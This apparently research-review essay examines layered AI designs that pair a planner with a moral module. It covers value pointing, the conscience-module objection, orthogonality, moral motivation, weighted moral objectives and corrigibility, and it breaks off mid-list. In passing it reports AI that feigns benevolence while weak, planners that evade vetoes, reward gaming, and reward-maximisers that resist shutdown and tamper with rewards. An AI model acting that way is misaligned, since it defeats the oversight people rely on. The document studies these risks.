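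In one example, a highly distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian, and an AI could take control of the car and steer it into a barrier, injuring the driver instead. If the driver's injury has a weight of 3, the AI would not do this to spare one pedestrian, but it would to spare four. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the driver is acting on a sudden malicious impulse, Sweeney's method averages the two weights, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.505, and two pedestrians are enough. If the AI is sure of the malice, the weight is 0.01 and one pedestrian is more than enough. The calculation is precise, but the weight can change by a factor of 300 depending on whether the AI interprets the driving as careless or malicious.

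### The dispute over the translator

In reply to comments, Sweeney proposed that a "weak AI", less capable than the agent it constrains, would interpret the situation. The weak AI would identify which breaches a plan involves, estimate the numbers for the formulas and return a verdict. If a user asked the main agent to make a lot of money, the agent would think of ways to do it, and the weak AI would reject those that involved stealing.

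An anonymous commenter objected that the list was unnecessary. If designers can get an AI to follow dozens of rules in ordinary language, they can also get it to follow one, such as to act on the values that people would endorse after long reflection. Working out what that rule implies requires modelling the world, which the AI has to do anyway to predict the effects of its plans. The commenter conceded that a narrow classifier might not understand the rule but could still answer a question like "does any step of this plan directly kill someone?". Many entries on the list are much harder to judge, however. To decide whether the agent is failing to spare distant people major emotional pain, the classifier would have to consider a plan's effects on the whole world.

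Sweeney replied that "make me lots of money" is a much simpler idea than "always do what a wise version of me would want". Ordinary people can recognise a lie or a theft, but nobody has yet extracted a coherent set of human values. A list that ordinary people can apply should therefore work for an early AI of limited ability.

The first comparison misses the objection, because the translator needs to understand the breaches, not how to make money. Some breaches are easier to recognise than what a wise person would want. Recognising an intentional killing, for example, usually does not require a theory of human values. But Sweeney defines a bad example as one that tends to reduce overall human well-being if people follow it, and a classifier that could judge this would be most of the way to understanding the one-sentence instruction. The reply therefore answers the objection for perhaps the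 most important part of the list, but not for much of the rest.

Current language models can discuss both the list and the sentence intelligently, so poor comprehension is no longer a strong reason to prefer the list. A better reason, which neither side emphasized, is that people can check the intermediate answers the list produces. For example, two reviewers can check whether step four of a plan takes someone's property without permission. They would have much less to check if the AI reported only that a wise person would approve.

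In later comments, Sweeney argues that wise people do not need a new conscience for each new situation and only have to work out how their existing one applies. This leaves nearly all the difficulty with the translator. Sweeney also wants developers to build the conscience into tamper-proof hardware. This would protect the list and the weights from interference, but a wrong description of the situation would still produce a wrong answer.

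### The pointers problem

A translator also has to know what the words on the list refer to. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly value things they infer and cannot directly observe. For example, we see a smile, but we care about the happiness we infer from it. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. On this account, human values are a function of latent variables in our model of the world. An AI may have a different model, and the pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in that model or in the world corresponds to our variables.

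Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is happening in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, and the person ranks that world as highly as one without it. When the pictures of such a world include news coverage of mass graves, the person ranks it lower. The AI may learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve this, because they can't foresee all the effects. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

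People also value things that do not exist. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. An AI that adopted this person's model of the world would make false predictions, while an AI with a better model would have nothing for "ghost" to refer to. A moral category can also lack a counterpart in an AI's model when the thing it describes is real. For example, a planner that models patients only by how likely they are to reply has no obvious counterpart to consent.

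One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that language would solve most of this. On this view, a very capable AI will understand English, so people can pick out the right variable in its model by describing it. Making the AI care about that variable would remain a separate problem. Another commenter answered that the same words can carry different concepts. For example, a person's concept of a fusion power generator may include safety requirements that the AI's more abstract and efficient concept leaves out. Wentworth replied that even if the AI has a matching concept, designers still need a way to locate it before they can connect anything to it. A layered design needs such a connection for the moral module's verdict on privacy to constrain a planner that represents the world in its own terms.

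### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth thought the problem might be solvable, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a recurring pattern and that studying one tells you something about the others. Five years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out exactly when one agent's concept must translate into another's in *Natural Latents*.

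They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Each agent's latent variable Λ has to account for the whole connection between the observables. Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when she can also work out her variable from either observable alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two widely separated portions is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one portion provide no information about the other.

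The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each of them to be recoverable from any variable Bob might choose. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

For a layered agent, Alice can stand for the moral module and Bob for the planner. "Someone is drowning" might come close to meeting the condition, since either video of the thrashing or audio of the shouts could be enough to detect it. Consent is less likely to meet the condition, because whether a patient agreed to share a diagnosis may depend on one sentence from last month that left no trace elsewhere. The planner may still represent that agreement, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

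The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the relevant observables, which is false once the planner has learned to predict them better than the module does. Further learning may also change the planner's concepts, as a later section discusses.

Some evidence suggests that concepts often match in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks appear to contain many concepts people can recognise, and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This makes it plausible that a planner will have usable counterparts to "person", "water" and "telephone". The evidence is weaker for borderline cases of consent or deception, on which people themselves disagree.

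### Who should do the matching

The goal system, a separate moral component, or both can classify acts into moral categories. In GRACE, the goal system and the Guard both do this.

The goal system is an obvious choice for classifying its own actions because it already predicts their effects, but it also benefits from describing them favourably. An assistant that scores well by keeping patients talking might count a vague promise to "let someone know" as a report of danger. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a planner compares many plans and keeps the one that looks best, so it tends to select plans whose compliance it has overestimated. Suppose its check wrongly passes one in every 100 plans that violate privacy, and its 500 highest-scoring plans all violate privacy. About five will pass, and the planner will choose the highest-scoring of those.

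A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that options can look good to a judge without being good, and that an approximate measure of value is almost never good enough once something optimises for it. The planner's search can also favour options that an independent checker wrongly approves, but the checker need not make the same errors as the planner.

Having the moral module classify the actions removes the conflict of interest, but the module then has to predict what the actions would do. It can use a directory to recognise an emergency number. To recognise that a series of trades manipulates a market, it needs roughly as much knowledge of markets as the trader has, and Sweeney's weaker AI might identify only a list of purchases and sales. The module would also have to improve whenever the planner did, which undermines the hope of attaching one small module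 to many different agents.

The two components could share a world model, so that the module evaluates the planner's forecasts. This takes fewer resources, but the module will also miss any effect that the planner fails to predict. Jahn and colleagues mention another option, in which the Moral Module hides morally sensitive facts from the goal system. This would stop the goal system from exploiting those facts, but it would also make it harder for the goal system to tell whether an action is permitted. For example, an assistant that does not know a location is private may reveal it by accident.

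Jahn and colleagues also suggest that in a more advanced version of GRACE, components could argue over what a norm or an action type means, and the Moral Advisor would settle the dispute. A human committee could handle a few such disputes but probably not one for every message. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the advisor would also usually see only part of the situation.

A more practical way to limit what the module must know is to make the goal system supply evidence, since checking a plan is often easier than finding one. For example, the assistant could be allowed to call any number it can show belongs to an emergency service, and the Guard would block the call if the evidence were missing. This works when a short piece of evidence is enough. A rule against sending a particular file outside a clinic needs even less, since a monitor only has to recognise the file and the address.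 But no short piece of evidence can establish that a plan will harm no one. To judge that independently, the module would need much of the planner's world model, because it would have to foresee harmful effects at least as well as the planner does.

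## Why knowing what is right need not move the agent

Even if engineers solved the translation problem and the moral module classified every plan correctly, the goal system might do nothing with the information about which plans are wrong. This is the main objection in principle to layered designs.

### The bolt-on and conscience-module objections

By 2010 AI-safety writers had put forward two versions of the objection. The first, from 2008, is mostly about engineering. It holds that developers cannot wait until they need friendliness to invent it, then add it to a finished AI. Nobody had designed neural networks with friendliness in mind, and it was hard to see how they reached their decisions. Programs produced by artificial evolution mostly did what their makers selected for, but sometimes did other things too. Proponents of this objection feared that the field would perfect techniques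 that could produce only unfriendly AI, and would then have to redo decades of work.

Today's leading systems are neural networks, and researchers still only partly understand their inner workings. But developers can change how a trained language model behaves by training it further on human feedback. This adds friendliness late, though it changes the same network that makes the plans. Developers therefore neither start afresh, as the objection called for, nor add a separate part, which it dismissed.

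The second version is about motivation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue that the task is to find, among the minds people could build, one that prefers to be friendly, rather than to create "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". They infer this from the claim that agents tend to preserve the goals they already have, which a later section examines. If the claim is right, an AI with good preferences does not need a conscience module, and an AI with bad ones will not come to share the module's values. They add that an AI with dangerous goals might imitate benevolence while weak so that people would not destroy it. Good behaviour in early tests would then reveal little about its preferences.

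In one thought experiment, someone asks a genie to fulfill their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie may have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it, or malicious, but it may also have understood the wish perfectly and not cared. The story is a reply to the objection that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would know that "make people happy" does not mean putting everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. It probably would know, but its goals would still be the ones its programmers wrote earlier, when they understood less than it does now. The programmers could tell it to adopt better values once it was clever enough to work them out, but they would have to express "better values" in a form that it would act on correctly before it understood the phrase.

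Some readers object that this assumes a goal written by hand. A language model learns what people mean by "friendly" from ordinary text, before anyone trains it to follow instructions, so developers can draw on that understanding when they shape its behaviour. This largely answers the point about timing, but it doesn't show that the resulting model cares about being friendly in situations unlike those in its training.

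### The argument step by step

Applied to a layered design, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal system chooses among plans by how well it expects each one to serve its goals.
2. New information changes what it expects from a plan, but it does not change the goals.
3. A moral verdict that reaches the goal system only as a report is new information.
4. Such a verdict therefore changes the agent's choice only when it bears on goals the agent already has.
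5. Adding a moral module to a finished goal system leaves its goals as they were.
6. When those goals conflict with morality, the goal system will therefore favour its goals. If another component enforces the verdict, the goal system has a reason to get around it.
7. A sufficiently capable goal system will succeed.

The conclusion is that a powerful agent is safe only if its own goals favour moral conduct.

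A formula expresses the first four steps. The planner picks the plan p with the highest value of

E[U | p, K]

where U measures how well its goals are met, K is everything it knows, and E is the expected value. A verdict added to K can affect the choice only by changing the expectation. For the delivery robot, the direct route was worth about 0.83, and a route twice as long, which we can suppose includes a rescue, about 0.68. Informing the robot that the rescue is obligatory changes neither number, so it still heads straight for the far shore. The verdict would matter if the robot expected its owners to switch it off for ignoring a drowning person, but then it would attempt the rescue only when it expected them to find out.

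The rest of the argument is much less secure. An engineer can make a moral module change the goals by adding the module's score to U. The last step is a prediction about whether the planner or the moral module will prevail, and that depends on how capable each is and how much the planner can do without the module's approval.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is a well-known general form of the claim that knowledge leaves goals unchanged. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be superb at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its final goal.

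Bostrom allows for some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that a belief about what is good cannot move anyone without some desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some moral beliefs could motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

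Critics reply that intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals. If people can question their aims, a more intelligent machine should be able to realise that making paperclips is not worth the destruction of humanity. The philosopher Peter Railton has also suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. It could then be difficult to remove moral sensitivity from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that such arguments concern the ability to reason about morality, which the thesis does not claim is independent of intelligence. A machine that wanted only paperclips might write excellent ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to replace it, since a machine with another goal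 would probably make fewer paperclips.

If Railton's suggestion is right, it would still be a problem for layered designs. A capable planner would acquire much moral understanding of its own, so moral knowledge would not stay in the moral module alone. The planner might use that understanding to help people, or to predict which of its plans the module would probably reject.

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis against conscience modules, but it also supports part of the case for them. If goals can vary independently of intelligence, a system at any level of intelligence can have moral goals. Designers could give a highly intelligent planner an objective that includes a moral score, and greater intelligence would not by itself make the planner drop that score. The thesis also allows the score to come from a separate component. But the same reasoning implies that moral knowledge stored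 outside the objective does not by itself motivate the planner.

Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that goals and skill are separable in practice. Dung notes that engineers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward they specify, even a badly chosen one, provided the reward is not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earned more points than playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for systems that can do a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy they are to build. Even if a superintelligence could have humane goals, we would still need to work out how to write those goals down.

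### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can make a moral judgement and remain unmoved by it. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must be motivated, at least slightly, to do it. A stronger desire can outweigh this motivation, and most internalists accept that depression or weakness of will can cancel it. Externalists think that moral judgements motivate people only because of some further fact about them, typically a desire. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% externalism.

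The dispute seems important for AI because internalism might give a reason to reject the orthogonality thesis. Suppose there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them, and judging something to be right always motivates. The superintelligence would then be motivated to do what is right.

Much of the debate concerns the amoralist, who talks about morality as competently as anyone but does not care about it. Externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples (Bromwich 2013). The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir describes an imaginary amoralist called Patrick, whose moral thinking appears perfectly good but who shows no inclination to act on it. Many internalists respond that amoralists do not really make moral judgements, but use words such as "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence,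 tells the judge that the crime was wrong.

As Wallace (2001) explains, Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's apparent lack of moral motivation as something to investigate. Internalists might say that he has a moral motive too weak for anyone to notice, while externalists say that he has none. Nothing is obviously wrong with the externalist explanation, so anyone who rules it out in advance has to justify doing so. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists can justify it only by assuming internalism. This seems right as a point about method, but internalists can still argue that their explanation fits the facts better.

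Michael Smith, who defends a form of internalism, bases his argument on how people's motives change with their moral opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. If Jones is a good and strong-willed person, we expect her to lose the inclination to protest. Smith thinks externalists can explain such reliable shifts only by supposing that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Such people would help a friend because helping was right, and care about the friend only as a means to being moral. Smith calls this a "fetish", since a good person cares about the friend directly.

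Svavarsdóttir accepts something close to the desire that Smith criticises, but denies that it crowds out other motives. A good person can want to be moral and also care directly about friends, honesty and fairness. The desire to be moral can lead someone from judging that they ought to help to wanting to help, without their ever thinking "this is the right thing to do". The new desire may later persist without support from the old one. This convincingly answers Smith's version of the fetishism charge.

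Wallace agrees with Svavarsdóttir about Patrick but thinks this account is incomplete, because it makes moral motivation look like a taste for clams, which some people have and others lack. Wallace thinks that moral considerations are reasons for action, so a person who grasps them and reasons well will be motivated by them. Patrick may accept that he is obliged to help a stranger but deny that the obligation gives him any reason to act. On Wallace's view, he is then mistaken, though not about what the word "obliged" means.

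None of these positions would make a moral module effective by itself. If externalism is true, the rest of the agent needs something that functions as a desire. Wallace's version requires that the agent treat moral facts as reasons, which a planner that maximises deliveries does not do. As Dung explains, even the strongest form of internalism does not rule out a machine that says "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips. It implies only that the machine is not making a sincere moral judgement.

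The argument about fetishism also applies to design. A designer could train a goal system to do whatever the module approves, or to care about particular things such as the safety of patients. The first kind of agent changes its conduct as soon as somebody corrects the module, just as Jones changes hers. But because it values approval, getting a harmful plan approved would serve its goal equally well. The second kind has less to gain from a mistaken verdict, but correcting the module would not by itself correct what it cares about. Svavarsdóttir describes a good person as having both a general desire to be moral and particular concerns, which suggests that a designer might want both.

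### What psychopathy and brain injury show

Psychopathy seems like a natural test of whether someone can know what is right without being motivated to do it. *Psychopaths and blame* and *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* both refer to the most widely used diagnostic tool, a 20-item checklist on which a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. The listed traits include charm, dishonesty and a lack of guilt.

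Results on moral judgement in psychopaths depend partly on what researchers ask. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) point out that Cima and colleagues (2010) found normal moral judgement in psychopaths when they asked whether an action was moral. Studies that asked "Would you do it?" tended to find a difference.

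Tassy and colleagues gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, deadly fumes are about to reach 53 hospital patients, and the student could divert the fumes into a room where a single patient is asleep. The students answered whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. They also filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, part of which measures callousness and shallow emotion. Scoring 10 points higher on that part went with about 49% higher odds of saying they would make the sacrifice (regression coefficient 0.40, p = 0.029). The odds of calling the sacrifice acceptable were only about 9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (0.09, p = 0.601).

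This is weaker evidence for knowing without caring than it may seem. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. None of the students had to act, and the study did not diagnose any of them as psychopaths. A person can also think it acceptable to divert the fumes and refuse to do it without contradiction, because "acceptable" does not mean "required". The students who chose the sacrifice may not have believed it was wrong.

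In half of the same study's moral dilemmas, the single victim was a relative, such as a cousin. This cut the odds that students would choose the sacrifice by about two thirds, but hardly changed how often they called it acceptable. Ordinary people's choices can evidently depend on something that has little effect on their moral judgements.

Other research casts doubt on whether psychopaths' moral judgement is intact. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, standard dilemmas do not separate the different influences on a person's answer. Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a lot about the five or very little about the rule against killing. Studies that separate these influences have repeatedly linked psychopathic traits to a weaker response to moral norms, in judgements as well as in decisions. An influential early study by Blair, described in *Morality,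 Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, found that psychopathic patients struggled to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

Aharoni and colleagues later made that task easier by telling participants that half of the listed acts belonged in each category. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse performance, though its emotional traits did. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent people can pick up patterns in how others use moral language, and that a lack of feeling becomes a handicap in cases those patterns do not cover. If so, caring about other people may help a person recognise unfamiliar wrongs.

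The evidence from brain injury is also mixed. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, are counterexamples to internalism. They reason normally about morality but often fail to act accordingly, and their skin conductance does not change as it usually would when they see emotional images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies, including that these patients lack genuine moral concepts or are motivated after all. Tassy and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment, in which disrupting another region, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, changed people's moral judgements but not their choices. These findings suggest that judging and choosing partly depend on different processes. They do not show that the brain has a moral module, since both regions are also involved in non-moral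 decisions.

Machines provide a clearer case. Delphi labels everyday conduct much as people do, but it has no task of its own that those labels could influence. Software can therefore classify conduct morally without being morally motivated, whatever turns out to be true of psychopaths.

### Agents that reason their way to moral goals

A more hopeful proposal would let an AI change its goals by thinking about them. Such a "free agent" has a model of the world, an evaluation that assigns a value to each possible state, and a mental workspace in which it can combine ideas and draw conclusions. The designer supplies the first evaluation, much as evolution gave people feelings of pleasure and pain. The agent can then use its own reasoning to revise what it values as well as how it pursues it.

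The hope is that such an agent would develop moral concerns roughly as people do. It would notice that it could have acted differently, ask whether any goal is worth pursuing, and perhaps conclude that the experiences of others matter. An agent that merely follows a code inherits any errors in it, and a criminal could swap it for another. A free agent's values would rest on a web of beliefs that is harder to replace. In one suggested experiment, researchers would ask a language model to rate the morality of some sentences, encourage it to reflect on what matters, and then ask for new ratings. In another, they would ask a model which training objective would produce a more moral model, and then train a successor on that objective.

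People do change their deepest aims after reflection, so it is not absurd to think that reasoning can change an agent's goals. Dung considers this as an objection to the orthogonality thesis and suggests that the aims people revise may not be their most basic drives, since nobody can remove the need to breathe by reasoning. Whether reasoning can change a machine's goals depends on how its designers build it. It can change a free agent's goals because the designer allows this. The free agent is an exception to the claim that information never alters goals, but it does not show that intelligence leads to morality.

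It also leaves the designer with a difficult choice of starting values and rules for revising them. The proposal accepts that some combinations could produce agents that want to do harm, and that an agent in a very simple environment might never learn to reflect at all. Critics have objected that it replaces the search for a safe goal with the search for a safe process of finding one. They also ask what would count as evidence for or against a moral conclusion. A person without sympathy who studies other people's values may use the knowledge to manipulate them, and a machine could do the same. There is little reason to expect agents with different starting points to converge on decent values until experiments show that they do.

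### Constraints that do not need the planner's agreement

Defenders of layered designs can grant that a planner may know what is right and not care, but reply that the design does not depend on its caring. A speed limiter works on a lorry whatever the driver thinks about speeding. In terms of the earlier formula, the critics have shown that adding a verdict to K, the planner's knowledge, is not enough. An engineer can instead use the verdict to change U, the objective, or to limit which plans the planner may choose.

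The robot crossing the river can be made to save the swimmer in two ways, neither of which requires it to understand why drowning is bad. If its objective gives the rescue a value of more than 0.15, the longer route scores higher than the direct one, so the robot takes it and saves the swimmer. If a veto instead rules out every plan that omits the rescue, the robot takes the longer route because it is the best one left, even though the robot still values only its delivery.

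Adding a moral term to the objective largely avoids the objection of Yudkowsky and colleagues, because the agent no longer acts against its preferences. It prefers whatever the moral score rewards, so its safety depends on how well the score captures what people care about and whether the moral term has enough weight. A veto, by contrast, does constrain the agent against its preferences. The planner would still rather take the direct route, so the veto has to hold against it, and the planner may find a harmful plan that the veto permits.

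## The moral score as part of the agent's objective

An engineer who adds a moral score to the agent's objective has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the task. Researchers have precise answers, at least for small artificial worlds.

### How large the moral weight must be

The simplest objective of this kind is a weighted sum:

total = task score + w × moral score

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The direct route scores 1 on the task, but the robot knocks somebody over, which scores −1 morally. The detour takes longer and scores 0.7 on the task and 0 morally. With the moral score weighted by w, the totals are 1 − w for the direct route and 0.7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour if w is greater than 0.3.

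In another part of town, roadworks make the detour so long that it scores only 0.1. There the robot takes the detour only if w is greater than 0.9. A robot with a weight of 0.5 would pass every test in the first place and knock somebody over in the second. For any such choice, the weight has to exceed

(task score given up) ÷ (moral score gained)

and a robot that must behave well everywhere needs a weight above the largest of these ratios. The hardest state therefore sets the weight for all the others. A state can be hard because good conduct costs a lot or because the moral difference is small. If the direct route past the roadworks only splashed a pedestrian, for a moral score of −0.01, the weight would have to exceed 90.

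The bridge robot shows the same effect. Dargasz computed that a moral weight of 0.53 is enough if the robot always starts from the same place. If it has to behave well from every possible state, the minimum rises to 3.56, because in one state the robot has almost reached the delivery point and must turn back to rescue somebody. Dargasz then trained the robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly too low for the guarantee to apply.

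A weight only just above the minimum leaves little room for error. With w = 0.31, the first two routes have totals of 0.69 and 0.70, so a robot that slightly misjudged either could choose the collision. But a very large weight magnifies any mistake in the moral score. With w = 100, a false alarm of 0.01 would cancel out the value of an entire delivery.

### Ethical embedding

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute the smallest weight on the moral score that works, which it calls solving the "ethical embedding" problem. The agent loses a point on the moral score whenever it breaks a norm and gains up to a point for a praiseworthy action. A policy is "ethical" if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. It is "ethical-optimal" if it also does at least as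 well on the task as any other ethical policy. A weight works if every policy that maximises the weighted sum is ethical-optimal. This has to hold for every such policy because a learning algorithm may settle on any of them.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds litter blocking the path. It can throw the litter aside, which is quick but may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin. Hitting the pedestrian breaks a norm, and using the bin is praiseworthy. Only three policies are best for some positive weight:

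| Policy | Task score | Moral score | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The algorithm first finds these candidates. It then takes the two with the highest moral scores and calculates the weight, w, above which the more moral one has the higher total score. Here 0.59 + 0.24w exceeds 1.43 + 0.12w when w is greater than 7. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using a standard learning method settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

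The method also works with several values ranked by lexicographic priority. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) prove that ordinary positive weights can reproduce any such ranking if the environment has finitely many states and actions. For two values, their proof generalizes the two-route calculation by setting the weight just above the largest ratio of task gain to moral loss over all states and less ethical policies. For more values, it merges the lower-ranked ones into one score and repeats the step.

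They tested this on a simulated car that ranks safety first, comfort second and reaching its destination third. The car loses 10 points for hitting a pedestrian or a bump. The algorithm gave the two moral values weights of 0.75 and 0.55, against 1 for the destination. The moral weights are lower, even though both values outrank the destination, because the penalties are already large. A weight alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a designer cares about a value. The resulting policy avoids every pedestrian and bump and scores 6 on the task, compared with 10 for a car that considers only its destination. The pedestrians move partly at random, so this example is an exception to Dargasz's remark that the method's inventors had tested it only in deterministic settings. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu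 and colleagues, 2026), a journal version, adds that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. In an artificial grid world with seven positions along each dimension, the 2023 computation took about 6 seconds for four values and nearly five hours for seven, partly because the world grew from 2,401 states to 823,543. Real streets have far more states, and nobody can list them. Dargasz could not enumerate even the bridge world's states by hand and had to estimate them by sampling.

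The 2022 proof also assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. None exists in a real dilemma, such as when the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else off the bridge. The two parts of the moral score then add up, so one praiseworthy act can offset one broken norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set true dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that there are good reasons for every option in such cases, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be fair for an evenly balanced dilemma, but it is less convincing when one norm matters more than the other and the score treats them as equal.

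### Moral penalties in text games

In large environments, designers usually have to choose the moral score's weight by trial and error. Much of the early evidence comes from text adventures, in which the agent reads a description of a scene and chooses what to do. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) added moral labels to 25 such games. In these games, a language model with some ethical knowledge steered the agent towards better conduct without lowering its game score.

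MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark from 2023, has 134 games with labels for conduct such as deception, killing and the pursuit of power. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain, one of its agents has an "artificial conscience", a classifier that flags harmful actions. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. If the harm score of an action exceeds a threshold, the agent uses a reduced value instead:

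Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

If λ is 10 and the best harmless action is worth 5 points, the agent will pass up a theft worth 12 points, since 12 − 10 is less than 5, but it will commit one worth 20. As before, λ must be large enough for the hardest state, but here no computation finds a sufficient value. Subtracting λ only when the agent chooses an action also does less than putting the penalty in the reward, which would lower the value of earlier steps that lead towards a theft, so the agent can learn to avoid situations where theft is tempting.

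Mujtaba and colleagues compared this agent with others on ten of the games, using a violation scale on which an agent acting at random scores 100. An agent trained only for reward earned 29.7 points in the games and scored 162 for violations. The artificial conscience reduced violations to 106 and lowered the game score by only 2 points. That is a good trade-off, but the agent still broke slightly more moral rules than one acting at random.

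Their own method leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its action probabilities with those of moral classifiers while it plays:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_moral(a)

At α = 0.5, violations fell to 100, but the agent scored only 15.6 points, not far above the random agent's 12. The comparison is a little unfair to the new method, because each of its agents tried to avoid just one kind of violation and the total counts all kinds. These agents often did better than the artificial conscience on the kind they targeted, for instance 79 against 98 for deception. The method's main advantage is that a designer can change α or the list of values without retraining anything.

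### A planner with a fixed cost module

An agent trained on a weighted sum of the two scores learns a single policy in which they are no longer separate. A planner can keep them separate by computing both whenever it compares plans. The AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed such a planner in a 2022 position paper. Its world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, a cost module scores the predicted states, and the planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost.

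The cost module has two parts. The "intrinsic cost" is fixed so that learning cannot change what the machine treats as bad. The "critic" learns to predict the intrinsic cost of states beyond the planner's horizon. With a critic, a robot that looks only five seconds ahead could still penalize a route that tends to end in a crowd. LeCun later suggested using fixed costs as guardrails that a machine would have to respect whatever task it received.

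The fixed part is easiest to write for quantities that sensors measure directly, such as the force of a collision. A cost for deceiving somebody would require identifying deception in the world model's internal representation, which raises the pointers problem again. The critic can also be wrong about distant consequences even if the intrinsic cost is perfect.

The planning half of LeCun's proposal has had some success. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, let robot arms pick up and move objects by searching for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. The objective measured only the distance from the goal, with no moral term, so the experiments did not test the proposal's guardrails.

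### Nayebi's five scores

Another way to make the moral part of an objective manageable is to narrow what it covers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) aims only for corrigibility, which means that people can correct the agent or shut it down. A corrigible agent does its task, but it shuts down when asked, does not stop people from asking, does not try to bring about its own shutdown, and builds only successors that are also corrigible.

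Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can secure all of this in every environment with three features. One is a shutdown action, after which the agent receives nothing. Another is a way to tamper with the reward, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The third is a set of catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. An agent that maximises its discounted reward will resist shutdown whenever it expects to gain by continuing. It will also tamper, because tampering yields more reward. If the normal maximum is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent can earn at most 100 without tampering, but tampering for a constant 2.1 earns 210. And if a large enough reward lies beyond a catastrophe, the agent will go through the catastrophe to get it.

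The remedy is to give the agent five scores, or "utility heads". Nayebi defines them for a one-round game in which an assistant has an action in mind. It can ask for permission and wait, act at once and disable the off switch, or shut itself off. It may also send the human a message. The scores are:

- U₁, deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting down.
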